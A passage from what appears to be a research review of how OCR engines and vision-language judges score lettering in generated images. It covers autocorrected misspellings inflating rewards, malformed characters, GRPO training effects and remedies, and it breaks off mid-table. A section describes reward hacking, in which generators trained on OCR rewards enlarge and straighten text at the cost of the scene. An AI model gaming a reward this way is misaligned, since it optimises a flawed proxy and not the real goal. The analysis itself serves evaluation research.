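VLMs that autocorrect mostly cause false acceptances, in which a picture with faulty text gets the score of a correct one, inflating the reward. An OCR engine's ordinary misreadings mostly cause false rejections, in which a picture with correct text is marked down. This is because any misreading of correct text lowers the score, while misreading a misspelling such as COEFEE raises it only if the result happens to be closer to COFFEE.

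Based on the figures above, the small version of PP-OCRv5 would misread about 14% of correct samples in printed English and 46% in artistic lettering. Most of these pictures would lose only part of their score, since the engine usually reads some of the letters correctly. In GRPO, even a partial loss can put a correct picture below its group's average.

Engines also produce false acceptances. The most common cause is probably a malformed letter that the engine reads as the intended character. An engine can also confuse look-alike letters, for example by reading the first E in COEFEE as an F, which differs by only one stroke.

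When an OCR engine misses text, it can make an image's score too low or too high. If the engine overlooks a requested word that is faint but correct, the image loses marks it deserves. If it overlooks gibberish that nobody asked for, the image gets full marks. Zhu and colleagues write that omitting distorted text lowers the edit distance and inflates the reward. This is true of unrequested text, but omitting a requested word usually raises the edit distance.

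### Comparing the three methods

Training requires reading many pictures. Sun and colleagues use 16 prompts with 16 candidates each, so every update involves at least 256 pictures. PP-OCRv5 takes 0.25 to 0.32 seconds per picture on an Nvidia A100 processor, depending on the version, so one processor could read 256 pictures in 64 to 82 seconds. PP-OCRv6_medium runs at a similar speed and has 34.5 million parameters, about 1/6,800 as many as Qwen3-VL-235B.

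| | Informed VLM judgement | Blind VLM transcription | OCR engine with string matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss spellings | Often misses deliberate errors in general, but no reliable rate exists for spelling | Corrected about 1% on clean pages for a typical model, and 8% to 59% in scenes designed to mislead | Usually copies them, but can confuse look-alike letters |
| Malformed characters | Can answer a question about them, but may not notice them | An ordinary transcript can't show them | Assigns them to a known character or misses them |
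| Unusual layouts | Can check each text against its intended position | Can include scattered text, but the order may vary | May miss curved, sideways or very large text, and plain string matching punishes a different order |
| Stylised fonts | Knowing the word may help with hard lettering, but may also hide errors | 53% accuracy for GPT-5.5 and 70% for Qwen3-VL-235B on artistic text | 54% to 71% accuracy for the PP-OCR versions shown above |
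| Cost | One VLM call per picture, or one for each question | One VLM call per picture, with longer output for longer text | About 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per picture on an A100 for PP-OCRv6 |

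## Malformed characters that both kinds of reader accept

An F with a third bar between its usual two is not a letter, but anyone who sees it on a COFFEE sign will know what the sign means. Most AI readers will also output COFFEE, so the transcript doesn't show the defect. Unlike an ordinary OCR engine, a VLM can report the defect if instructed to, but in tests from 2026 VLMs seldom did so reliably.

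### Why a transcript cannot contain a broken letter

A transcript can contain only characters from a fixed list, so a reader that reaches the three-barred F has to output F, output another letter such as E, or leave a gap.

The Chinese character 基 ("base") has two short horizontal strokes inside its upper part. If the generator draws only one, the result is not a character, but 基 is still the closest match. *TextVerifier* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a malformed 基 that both a VLM and an OCR engine, PP-OCRv6, accept. PP-OCRv6 reads it with a confidence above 0.99.

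Sometimes a missing stroke produces a different real character, and a literal transcript does show the error. A Q without its tail is an O, and 太 ("too") without its dot is 大 ("big"). Chen and colleagues argue that a wrong shape in English usually changes the word, while a malformed Chinese character usually still reads as the intended one. This is plausible, since Chinese characters have more strokes and can more easily lose one and stay recognizable, but they measured only Chinese text.

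Two readers can also interpret the same malformed character differently. *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (Xie, Ye and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which an OCR model read a malformed character as a similar-looking wrong one, which earned no credit, while a VLM used the surrounding text to read it as the requested character, which earned full credit.

Researchers who study Chinese spelling met this limit earlier. Chinese has separate words for a real character used in the wrong place (别字) and a shape that is not a character (错字). Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Real-World Writing Assistance* that computers have no codes for 错字, so the existing plain-text spell-checking datasets could not include them. They photographed school essays instead, and their annotators typed an X for every shape that was not a character. The essays contained 6,349 such shapes and 5,670 misused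 real characters.

A VLM can also mark malformed letters, because its vocabulary can express any marker the instructions define. The fixed list of characters therefore explains why malformed letters don't show up in ordinary transcripts, but not why a VLM would miss them when told to mark them.

### The TextPecker test

In February 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested whether existing systems could mark such flaws. Their test set has 1,061 items, about half covering a whole picture and half a single region of text. Of these, 861 come from generated pictures, in which annotators had marked the flawed characters. Another 100 contain synthetic text with altered strokes, and 100 contain normal synthetic text. Zhu and colleagues gave all the VLMs the same instruction, to transcribe the text and replace each structurally flawed and unrecognisable character with a marker.

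The scoring program compares the number of markers with the true number of flawed characters. The two counts match if:

0.7 × true count ≤ number of markers ≤ true count ÷ 0.7

If a picture has ten flawed characters, any number of markers from 7 to 14 is a match. If it has one or two, the number must be exact. Zhu and colleagues compute precision, recall and F1 from the matches. The following definitions fit their published figures:

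precision = flawed pictures with a matching count ÷ pictures in which the system marked any flaw

recall = flawed pictures with a matching count ÷ all flawed pictures

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On English pictures, GPT-5 had a precision of 0.196, a recall of 0.150 and an F1 of 0.170. The recall means that it got the count about right in 15% of the flawed pictures. The table gives results for whole pictures. Its last two columns come from a separate task that measures how much of the proper text in generated pictures each system reads correctly.

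| System | Marking flaws: English F1 | Marking flaws: Chinese F1 | Reading text: English recall | Reading text: Chinese recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| PP-OCRv5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

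None of these systems could serve as a detector of malformed characters. The synthetic items don't explain the low scores, since InternVL3-8B's Chinese F1 was even lower, at 0.11, on real generated images alone. Directing the models to one region of text raised F1 slightly in English, to 0.27 for GPT-5 and 0.29 for InternVL3-8B. But their reading scores fell, which suggests that they had trouble finding the region from its coordinates.

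The English and Chinese pictures in Zhu and colleagues' data are not directly comparable. Most of the English ones came from different generators, including some much older models, so the kinds of flaw probably differ too.

### What the scores leave open

PP-OCRv5's score of zero is little evidence about its perception. The engine cannot follow an instruction and has no marker for a flaw, so it would score about zero even if its internal probabilities perfectly separated well-formed letters from malformed ones. Its tiny Chinese score may come from stray symbols that the program counted as markers.

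A VLM can match the count of flawed characters without finding the right ones. If a picture has three flawed letters, a model that marks three well-formed letters instead gets a match, while a model that correctly marks only two of the flawed ones does not. The scores could therefore overstate or understate how well the models find flawed characters, and the published totals do not show which error is more common.

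The instruction is also ambiguous. It asks for a marker only where a character is flawed and unrecognisable. A model that detects an F's third bar but still recognises the letter could reasonably write F. This reading may explain some of the low recall.

The reading scores help rule out the explanation that the models could not make out the text. Qwen3-VL-8B read more of the text than any other untrained system in both languages, but matched the count of flaws in less than 2% of flawed pictures. Being good at reading generated text evidently does not make a model good at finding its defects. The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro is less clear because it read only 42% of the English text correctly, far less than much smaller models. The output format or some other feature of the task may have lowered both of its scores.

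### One character at a time

A test by Chen and colleagues, published in October 2026, avoids the counting problem. They cropped 7,358 Chinese characters from 308 generated pictures, and annotators marked 642 of the characters as errors. Each VLM received one cropped character at a time, with the intended character, and had to judge whether every stroke was correct, ignoring font, weight, colour and texture.

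For PP-OCRv6, the researchers used the engine's confidence instead of its transcript, and counted a character as flagged if the confidence fell below a threshold.

| System | Malformed characters flagged (of 642) | Correct characters flagged (of 6,716) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 (6%) | 57 (0.8%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78 (12%) | 66 (1.0%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 347 (54%) | 1,122 (17%) |
| PP-OCRv6, threshold of 0.90 | 223 (35%) | 140 (2%) |
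| PP-OCRv6, best threshold | 400 (62%) | 479 (7%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 94% of the malformed characters, though it flagged them about seven times as often as correct ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged far more characters, but three-quarters of its flags were false alarms.

The OCR engine's confidence did better than either approach. At its best threshold, it caught more errors than Gemini with fewer than half as many false alarms. This result is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the test answers, but even the fixed threshold of 0.90 caught nearly three times as many errors as Qwen3.8-Max. An engine that scores zero for marking flaws can therefore still provide useful information about them through its confidence. A reward that uses only the transcript discards this information, but one that includes confidence, like Sun and colleagues' reward for NextFlow, may penalise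 some malformed characters.

The VLMs in this test could see the intended character, so their errors may reflect the request as well as poor perception. Software proposed the crops before people checked them, so the sample probably leaves out shapes too distorted for the detector to find. Chen and colleagues also built a competing checker, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour PP-OCRv6 over the VLMs.

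Models also miss malformed characters in handwriting. In *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find malformed characters in handwritten Chinese. Most had an F1 below 2 out of 100, and GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better. The most common failure was to replace a malformed character with the nearest real one. People did almost perfectly on the basic language tasks, so the flaws were visible.

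Researchers nevertheless use VLMs to check lettering quality. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to estimate the share of clearly readable characters in generated pictures, and most generators scored well. Those estimates may be accurate, but a legible character can still have an extra stroke. The study also found consistent error rates with PaddleOCR and DeepSeek-OCR. This agreement makes ordinary misreadings less of a concern, but it isn't evidence that the characters are well formed, because both systems could read the three-barred F as an ordinary F.

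### Restoring a flaw or ignoring it

Zhu and colleagues describe two ways readers fail to report flaws. In misinterpretation, the reader reports a flawed character as a proper one, often influenced by its language prior. In invisibility, it leaves out a blurred or distorted region.

Reading a malformed character as the requested one always inflates the string score, while leaving text out can raise or lower it. In these invented examples, the last column counts each malformed shape as one wrong character.

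| Requested text | What the picture shows | Reading | Score given | Score with flaws counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COFFEE | COFFEE with one malformed F | COFFEE | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| FRESH COFFEE | The same words with one malformed F | FRESH | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| FRESH COFFEE | FRESH and a word of ten unreadable shapes | FRESH | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| COFFEE | COFFEE and a word of six unreadable shapes | COFFEE | 1.00 | −0.17 |

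In the second row, the reader drops a whole word because of one bad letter, which lowers the picture's score far more than it should. In the third, the generator drew ten shapes for a six-letter word, so leaving them out lowers the score less than counting them all would. The fourth row is the most serious case because the gibberish doesn't lower the score at all.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* reports that when VLMs skipped parts of historical documents, the omissions generally showed up in the error rates. Someone who monitors the scores might therefore notice that a reader is skipping requested words, but the scores don't reveal when a reader restores a malformed character or ignores a patch of gibberish.

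Under this formula, gibberish may not lower the transcript score even when the reader reports it. Xie and colleagues give the transcript full marks if the requested text appears anywhere in it, so the fourth row would still get a transcript score of 1 if the reader reported the extra shapes.

### Where style ends and a defect begins

A system that marks malformed characters needs a rule for what counts as malformed. Zhu and colleagues count distortions that impair recognition, including blur, warping, missing strokes and stray marks. Chen and colleagues count any departure from a character's correct strokes or components, even if the character is easy to read, but exclude differences in font, calligraphy and artistic style. An easily legible F with an extra bar is therefore an error under Chen and colleagues' definition but arguably not under Zhu and colleagues', which can count a blurred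 character as flawed even when every stroke is in place.

How broadly a study defines a flaw can affect its results. When Chen and colleagues ran the reader that Zhu and colleagues had trained to mark flaws, it flagged 531 characters that Chen and colleagues' annotators had accepted. Some of these disagreements were presumably mistakes, and others may reflect the broader definition used to train the reader.

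Decorative lettering makes both rules hard to apply. Designers join strokes, add symbols and turn parts of letters into pictures, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such text has no single correct form. On images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, their trained reader's F1 fell from 0.75 on normal lettering to 0.57 on extremely stylised lettering. Untrained InternVL3-8B scored 0.00 and 0.09 on the same two sets, so its score had no room to fall.

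The style of text can lead VLMs to make mistakes even when the characters are correct. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), changing how text was drawn altered VLMs' accuracy on tasks by up to 38 percentage points, and a handwriting font lowered accuracy the most. In Li, Kuang and colleagues' test, one model flagged an untidy but correct 违 ("violate") as malformed.

People seem to agree fairly well when reading plain handwriting. Three annotators independently transcribed and corrected each school essay image, and their agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. That figure covers whole sentences in ordinary handwriting, so agreement about a neon sign or a logo could be much lower.

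The rest of the lettering can help show whether an odd character is a defect or part of the design. A stencil font leaves a gap in every E, so a gap in one E of COFFEE is probably deliberate if the other E has it too, and probably a defect if not. A checker that examines each character separately cannot make this comparison. If it marks unusual designs as flaws, training on its scores would push generators towards plain fonts, even when the prompt asks for more elaborate ones.

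## How a corrected reading inflates the reward

When a reader restores a misspelled word or a malformed letter, the picture earns a higher score than its lettering deserves. The excess is the reward inflation:

reward inflation = score given − score for a literal reading

A COEFEE sign earns a reward of 1 if the reader transcribes it as COFFEE and 0.83 if the reader transcribes it exactly, so the inflation is 0.17. If the reader misreads a correct sign, the inflation is negative. In Xie and colleagues' example, a VLM read a malformed Chinese character as the correct one, and the character earned full credit. A reader that marks it as malformed would give it no credit, so the inflation is 1.

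### Near misses, corrections and the average score

Across many pictures, the inflation depends on both the generator and the reader. If every faulty picture has exactly one wrong letter, the expected inflation per picture is:

expected inflation = share of pictures with a near miss × share of near misses that the reader corrects × score lost per wrong letter

Suppose 20% of a generator's COFFEE signs have one wrong letter. A reader that corrects 1% of them, the typical rate on clean printed pages, inflates the average score by 0.0003. A reader that corrects 59% of them, the highest rate in Cheng and colleagues' misleading scenes, inflates it by 0.02.

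A corrected reading also inflates the reward more when the scoring formula penalises near misses heavily. If the requested text is FRESH COFFEE, restoring one letter adds 0.08 to the string score, 0.125 to Cui and colleagues' eight-question score and 0.63 to Sun and colleagues' confidence-aware reward, which has a maximum of 2. On a long poster, restoring one letter barely changes the string score but still adds 0.125 to the eight-question score.

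Even a small inflation can change which of two generators looks better. For example, one generator might put a wrong letter in 40% of its COFFEE signs, for an average of 0.933 when the signs are read literally. Another might spell every word correctly but leave 5% of its signs blank, for an average of 0.95. If the reader corrects half of the misspelled signs, the first generator's average rises to 0.967 and overtakes the second's, because a reader can restore a wrong letter more easily than a missing word.

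### A GRPO group of four signs

OCR-derived rewards have shaped several well-known generators. In their paper on the poster editor TextRefine, Wang and colleagues list Seedream 2.0, Seedream 3.0, X-Omni and BLIP3o-NEXT. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, give the usual GRPO formula for a picture's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

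Suppose a generator draws four signs for the word COFFEE that read COFFEE, COEFEE, COFEE and CQEFEE. A literal reader gives them string scores of 1, 0.83, 0.83 and 0.67, with an average of 0.83 and a standard deviation of about 0.12. The table shows the advantages for this reader and for three less reliable ones.

| Sign | Literal reader | Reader corrects every misspelling | Reader corrects only COEFEE | Reader corrects COEFEE and misreads the correct sign as COFEE |
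|---|---|---|---|---|
| COFFEE | +1.41 | 0 | +0.90 | 0 |
| COEFEE | 0 | 0 | +0.90 | +1.41 |
| COFEE | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| CQEFEE | −1.41 | 0 | −1.51 | −1.41 |

With a literal reader, training makes the correct spelling more likely and the worst one less likely. If the reader reads all four as COFFEE, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the generator learns nothing about spelling from the group. If the reader corrects only COEFEE, training reinforces that misspelling as strongly as the correct word. In the last column, the reader corrects a misspelled sign and also misreads the correct one, perhaps because its font is ornate, so training reinforces only the misspelled sign.

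Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the penalty. If three signs say COFFEE and the fourth says COEFEE, a literal reading gives the first three an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth −1.73. The advantages would be the same for one wrong letter on a 240-character poster, even though it lowers the reward by only 0.004 instead of 0.17. Reading that letter as correct therefore removes the whole signal, even on a long poster where the inflation looks negligible. Some newer methods keep the size of the difference. For example, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) subtracts the group average in its text-rendering experiment without dividing by the standard deviation.

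### Consistent and inconsistent correction

A reader that always accepts the same misspelling does more lasting harm than one that accepts it at random. The difference shows up in a formula that He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use to analyse training. If training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original generator, the best achievable mix of outputs is:

final share of a spelling ∝ original share × exp(reward ÷ β)

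Here β is the strength of the penalty, and the shares must add up to 100%. If two spellings earn the same reward, training doesn't change the ratio between their shares.

In the next table, the original shares are invented and β is 0.05. The rewards are the same string scores as before.

| Spelling | Before training | Literal reader | Reader corrects every misspelling | Reader always corrects COEFEE | Reader corrects COEFEE half the time, at random |
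|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COFFEE | 50% | 97% | 50% | 71% | 92% |
| COEFEE | 20% | 1% | 20% | 28% | 7% |
| COFEE | 20% | 1% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| CQEFEE | 10% | under 0.1% | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If the reader corrects every misspelling, training neither improves the spelling nor makes it worse. If the reader always corrects COEFEE, training makes that misspelling more common, raising it from 20% to 28% of the signs. This happens because training suppresses the other two misspellings, and COFFEE and COEFEE take over their share in the original ratio of 5 to 2. The average score rises from 0.93 to almost 1.00, so the training looks like a complete success. When the signs are read literally, the average is only 0.95, and the inflation has grown from 0.03 to 0.05.

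Random correction weakens the signal but does not erase it. COEFEE still earns less than COFFEE on average, so it becomes rarer, though it remains about five times as common as with a literal reader. Real training may stop well before it reaches these shares, and GRPO's scaling changes the exact numbers. The general point should still hold, because training cannot separate two spellings that always earn the same reward.

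By this reasoning, a correction rate of 1% would be nearly harmless if corrections were random, but they don't seem to be. Qwen3-VL-4B restored short words more often than long ones, and Cheng and colleagues' models made more corrections when the surroundings suggested the right word. A short, common word on a café sign meets both conditions, so judges could correct misspellings of it far more often than average.

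### Benchmark scores compared with a stricter reading

Measuring inflation directly would require a literal transcript of every picture a benchmark scores. Zhu and colleagues come closest to this. They used their trained reader to rescore pictures from three benchmarks with their word-matching formula, and counted each character marked as malformed as an error. The table shows some of the results for generators before any reward training. SD3.5-M is the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

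| Generator and language | Benchmark | Benchmark's own score | Structure-aware score | Characters marked as malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | OneIG-Bench | 0.954 | 0.732 | 10.6% |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | LongText-Bench | 0.920 | 0.834 | 7.6% |
| Qwen-Image, English | OneIG-Bench | 0.871 | 0.814 | 4.5% |
| Flux.1 [dev], English | OneIG-Bench | 0.567 | 0.585 | 12.5% |
| SD3.5-M, English | OneIG-Bench | 0.441 | 0.513 | 15.2% |
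| SD3.5-M, English | CVTG-2K | 0.368 | 0.491 | 13.1% |

Overlooked defects alone don't explain the gaps between the two scores. If they did, SD3.5-M should have had a large gap in the same direction as Qwen-Image, because it has a larger share of malformed characters. Instead, its structure-aware scores are higher than the benchmarks' own. The 0.22 gap in the first row may therefore not be entirely inflation.

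Both the readers and the scoring formulas differ. CVTG-2K's own score is word accuracy, which gives no credit for a word with one wrong letter. Word matching is more lenient on a generator that makes many small mistakes, but stricter on one that adds text.

The share of malformed characters roughly indicates how much of the Chinese gap could be inflation. If OneIG-Bench's reader accepted every malformed character, and each one lowered the score as much as any other wrong character, they would account for about 0.11 of the 0.22 gap. The real figure could be lower, since Chen and colleagues found that the same trained reader often flags characters that people accept. A clean test would apply one formula to both transcripts of the same pictures.

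Zhu and colleagues' results also show that an imperfect OCR reward can still improve a generator. Training Qwen-Image on an ordinary OCR reward raised its structure-aware score on Chinese OneIG-Bench from 0.732 to 0.856 and cut the share of malformed characters from 10.6% to 5.5%. Presumably the OCR engine misreads the worst shapes, so the generator gets a higher reward by avoiding them. The benchmark's own score had little room to rise and went only from 0.954 to 0.984, which suggests that a lenient benchmark can hide progress as well as defects.

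### Two measures that move in opposite directions

On CVTG-2K, the two kinds of score disagree about which version of SD3.5-M is better. Zhu and colleagues trained one version on an OCR reward and another on their structure-aware reward:

| SD3.5-M on CVTG-2K | Benchmark's own score | Structure-aware score | Characters marked as malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.368 | 0.491 | 13.1% |
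| Trained on the OCR reward | 0.513 | 0.671 | 5.7% |
| Trained on the structure-aware reward | 0.596 | 0.593 | 5.6% |

Switching from the OCR reward to the structure-aware one raised word accuracy by 0.083 but lowered the structure-aware score by 0.078. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that OCR-based measures can overestimate flawed text. That explanation is doubtful because the two trained versions have almost the same share of malformed characters (last column), whereas it requires the version with higher word accuracy to have more overlooked defects.

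Surplus text is another possible explanation. A generator could draw more of the requested words correctly but also repeat some or add others, which could raise its word accuracy and lower its word-matching score. Zhu and colleagues do not report the number of surplus words, so this is a guess.

The drop recurred in a second experiment, so it is probably not a fluke. That experiment used a different version of the trained reader and additional rewards for image quality, and SD3.5-M's structure-aware score on CVTG-2K was 0.587 with the structure-aware reward and 0.621 with the OCR reward. Flux.1 [dev] showed a similar disagreement between scores on LongText-Bench in the first experiment. With the structure-aware reward, the benchmark's own score was 0.075 higher, but the structure-aware score was 0.035 lower. Flux.1 [dev]'s drop did not recur in the second experiment.

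### Larger, bolder and straighter text

A generator can also raise its OCR score without any autocorrection, by drawing text that is easier for the engine to read. This is a form of reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines as optimising an imperfect substitute for the real goal in a way that makes results worse by that goal.

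The clearest example is in *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026), which trained Flux.1 [dev] on an OCR reward with both Flow-GRPO and its own method, which learns from pictures generated in advance. Under Flow-GRPO, the generator made its lettering larger, bolder and straighter, and the rest of the scene lost detail. In one picture, a map turned into a giant banner and everything else on it disappeared.

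The reward encouraged this because the OCR engine had trouble with slanted text. In one example, GDRO's picture had the right words at a steep angle and scored 0.50, while Flow-GRPO's picture, with large, level text, scored 1.0.

To track the damage, Wang and colleagues combined the OCR score with ratings from UnifiedReward, a model that scores pictures from 1 to 5 for their match to the prompt, coherence and style:

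combined score = OCR score × (average rating − 3) + 0.2

Twenty-one people also judged 20 sets of pictures, picking the best in each set for text accuracy, match to the prompt and overall quality. The percentages in the table are shares of those votes, and the remaining votes were ties.

| Version of Flux.1 [dev] | OCR score | Combined score | Best text | Best match to prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
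| Before training | 0.584 | 0.449 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.871 | 0.548 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.954 | 0.481 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| GDRO, 300 steps | 0.872 | 0.570 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |

Between 160 and 400 steps, the OCR score kept rising while the combined score fell. The voters called text accuracy a tie 83% of the time, so people could see little improvement from the last 0.08 points of OCR score. Votes for quality fell by more than half over the same period.

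The effect on inflation is nearly the reverse of autocorrection's. The slanted words were correct, so their score of 0.50 was too low, an inflation of −0.50. Enlarging and straightening the text raised the score to what a literal reading deserves. A person checking only the spelling would find nothing wrong with the final picture, but would immediately notice the error in a COEFEE sign that had received full marks. A more literal reader would fix the COEFEE score but would not bring back the lost scenery, because the text score does not measure scenery.

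### How general the damage is

Other groups have measured similar losses with related generators. Mao and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to raise the OCR accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.58 to 0.91, but evaluators found the pictures less attractive and lower in quality than before. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) reports that Flow-GRPO raised SD3.5-M's OCR score from 0.59 to 0.96 but lowered its score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, from 0.85 to 0.31. The paper's own training method had almost the same effect, with scores of 0.97 and 0.37. He and colleagues show examples of blurry backgrounds, noise and other visual defects in pictures from OCR-trained generators.

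The pictures can also become too similar. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, compared training methods at the same OCR score of 0.96. Adding a reward for variety made the pictures for each prompt 17% more diverse than using a standard penalty for drifting from the original generator, and took only 1% more training time.

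The damage can be avoided. GDRO reached the same OCR score as the shorter Flow-GRPO run, and its images received about as many votes for quality as the untrained generator's. Cui and colleagues trained generators on VLM verdicts, and people preferred the results to the originals both for the text and for how well it blended into the scene. When Sun and colleagues trained NextFlow, word accuracy rose and so did CLIPScore, a measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, from 0.807 to 0.822. That is weaker evidence, because correct lettering itself improves the match. In the GDRO study, UnifiedReward's rating for the match to the prompt also rose during the first 160 steps of Flow-GRPO, even though people already liked the pictures less.

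### Remedies that leave misspellings alone

The usual remedies are to restrain the generator or to reward other qualities as well. Both can protect the rest of the image, but neither makes the model that scores the text read it more literally. When Mao and colleagues used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original generator, OCR accuracy reached 0.80 instead of 0.91. *Velocity Matching* adds the OCR score to three measures of appeal and match to the prompt, with equal weight. Zhu and colleagues write that training on text alone inevitably harms image quality. In one of their experiments, they gave the OCR reward a weight of 7, against 3 for two measures of appeal.

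When a reward adds the string score to other scores, a reader that corrects misspellings can make a misspelled sign win. Suppose a picture with a COEFEE sign scores 0.05 higher on looks than one with a COFFEE sign. With a literal reading, the correct sign wins by 0.12. If the reader corrects the misspelling, the text scores tie and the misspelled sign wins by 0.05. In a group where every sign is read as COFFEE, differences in looks still produce nonzero advantages, so training continues, but it selects for looks and ignores spelling.

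These other rewards do not reliably penalize small defects. Hong and colleagues tested several of them on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible defects such as distorted objects. HPS, a model of human preferences, gave the defective picture the higher score in 94 pairs. A reward based on object detection gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. The test did not cover lettering, but a wrong letter is usually a smaller flaw than a distorted object.

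The more selective restraint proposed by He and colleagues would probably miss misspellings too. Their method compares a picture's rank on the OCR reward with its ranks on two models of visual appeal, and restrains training only for the roughly 10% of pictures whose OCR rank differs most from the other two. An ugly picture with huge lettering would stand out. But if the reader read COEFEE as COFFEE, an attractive café with that sign would rank highly on all three measures, so the method would not restrain training on it.

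## Getting a vision-language model to transcribe literally

The most direct way to stop a judge from accepting COEFEE is to make it read more literally. Researchers have tried changing the prompt, the model's internal calculations, its training and the scoring formula. Nearly all the tests used documents, photographs or handwriting, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to generated images.

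### Instructions not to correct

The simplest remedy is an extra sentence in the prompt. Lee and colleagues warned two small VLMs that a page might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, and told them to transcribe everything exactly as it appeared. On FaithC4's printed English pages, the warning cut the rise in errors caused by altered spelling by 30% to 50%. The total error rate, calculated here by adding the reported rise to the error rate on the original pages, fell by less because the models also made more mistakes on those pages.

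| Model and prompt | Original pages | Scrambled | Look-alike letters | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, plain | 0.29% | 2.33% | 2.34% | 1.98% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, told not to correct | 0.66% | 1.73% | 1.99% | 1.79% |
| The same, with thinking on | 0.29% | 1.50% | 1.81% | 1.55% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, plain | 0.25% | 1.73% | 1.88% | 0.99% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, told not to correct | 0.34% | 1.38% | 1.44% | 0.84% |
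| The same, with thinking on | 0.44% | 1.51% | 1.42% | 0.85% |

The results do not show how many of the remaining errors were autocorrections. Most errors on altered pages are in words the researchers did not alter, so the instruction may have made the models more careful in general without reducing autocorrection much.

With thinking on, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote no reasoning and Qwen3.5-4B returned empty reasoning blocks, so those rows do not really test reasoning. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on original pages still went back down to 0.29%, so part of the increase that seemed to come from the instruction may be variation between runs.

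Having models think first or recheck the image did not help much either. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama found that Qwen3.8-27B with thinking turned on corrected false handwritten equations about 11 times as often as chance would predict, compared with 9 times without thinking. Liu, Shu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-3B its first answer and asked it to check the image again. Its score on TextHalu-Bench, their test of misleading text in photographs, rose only from 48.3 to 48.5, and the running time more than doubled.

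An instruction to copy equations exactly, even if they were wrong, reduced repairs in all ten open VLMs that Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested. Repair rates ranged from 0.9% to 8.0% without the instruction and from 0% to 6.2% with it. Six of the ten models still made repairs at more than twice the chance rate.

Some evaluations of generated images already use strict prompts. In *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (2026), the judge compares generated white-on-black text with a reference image. The judge's instructions include "Do NOT correct errors" and a ban on using the caption to fill in missing text. Under the evaluation prompt in *PromptEcho* (2026), the judge must compare text character by character and give a picture 0 for any text error. To find out whether such wording helps, researchers would have to run the same judge on the same pictures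 with and without it.

### Asking for characters before words

The order in which a model gives its answers also matters. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked the models to report one digit and then transcribe the whole equation in the same reply. In up to 13.7% of replies for one set of images, a model reported the handwritten digit correctly but then replaced it in the equation with the digit that made the sum true. When the equation came first, the reported digit tended to match the altered equation.

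A judge could likewise list the sign's letters (C, O, E, F, E, E) before writing any word, and a program could score the list. *PromptEcho* instead has the judge write the expected text before the text it found. Having just written COFFEE, the judge could be more likely to write it again when transcribing the sign.

Isolating each character removes the context, but it can also make transcription much less accurate. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama cropped every handwritten symbol and had the models read each one alone, repairs fell sharply in six of the ten models, but accuracy on true equations fell by 24 to 85 percentage points because the models lost the context that helps with unclear handwriting. Asking about one position at a time in the full image was even worse, since the models lost track of the positions and got at most 3.6% of true equations entirely right. Cropping might reduce accuracy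 less on a sign with clear printed letters.

### Asking for spelling mistakes

A judge could also work as a proofreader. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (Liang and Zhang, 2025) tested this with ReViCo, a benchmark of real-world pictures containing Chinese or English text. Volunteers searched the web for pictures with spelling mistakes, and the researchers added error-free pictures from an existing dataset. The models had to list each misspelling with its correction, or say there were none.

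GPT-4o reported errors in only 48.1% of the pictures that had any, even though the prompt was entirely about spelling. When it did report an error, it was right 98.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 67.8% of the faulty pictures, with a precision of 70.0%. In a sample of 50 faulty pictures, people fully corrected 41 and GPT-4o corrected 16. GPT-4o may have missed errors because it autocorrected the text, but it may also have overlooked some of the text.

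Liang and Zhang tried two ways of improving the results. In one, the model first transcribes all the text and then looks for errors. In the other, it first summarises the picture, including the surroundings. These are the F1 scores for correcting individual words or characters:

| Model | Direct question | Transcribe first | Summarise first |
|---|---|---|---|
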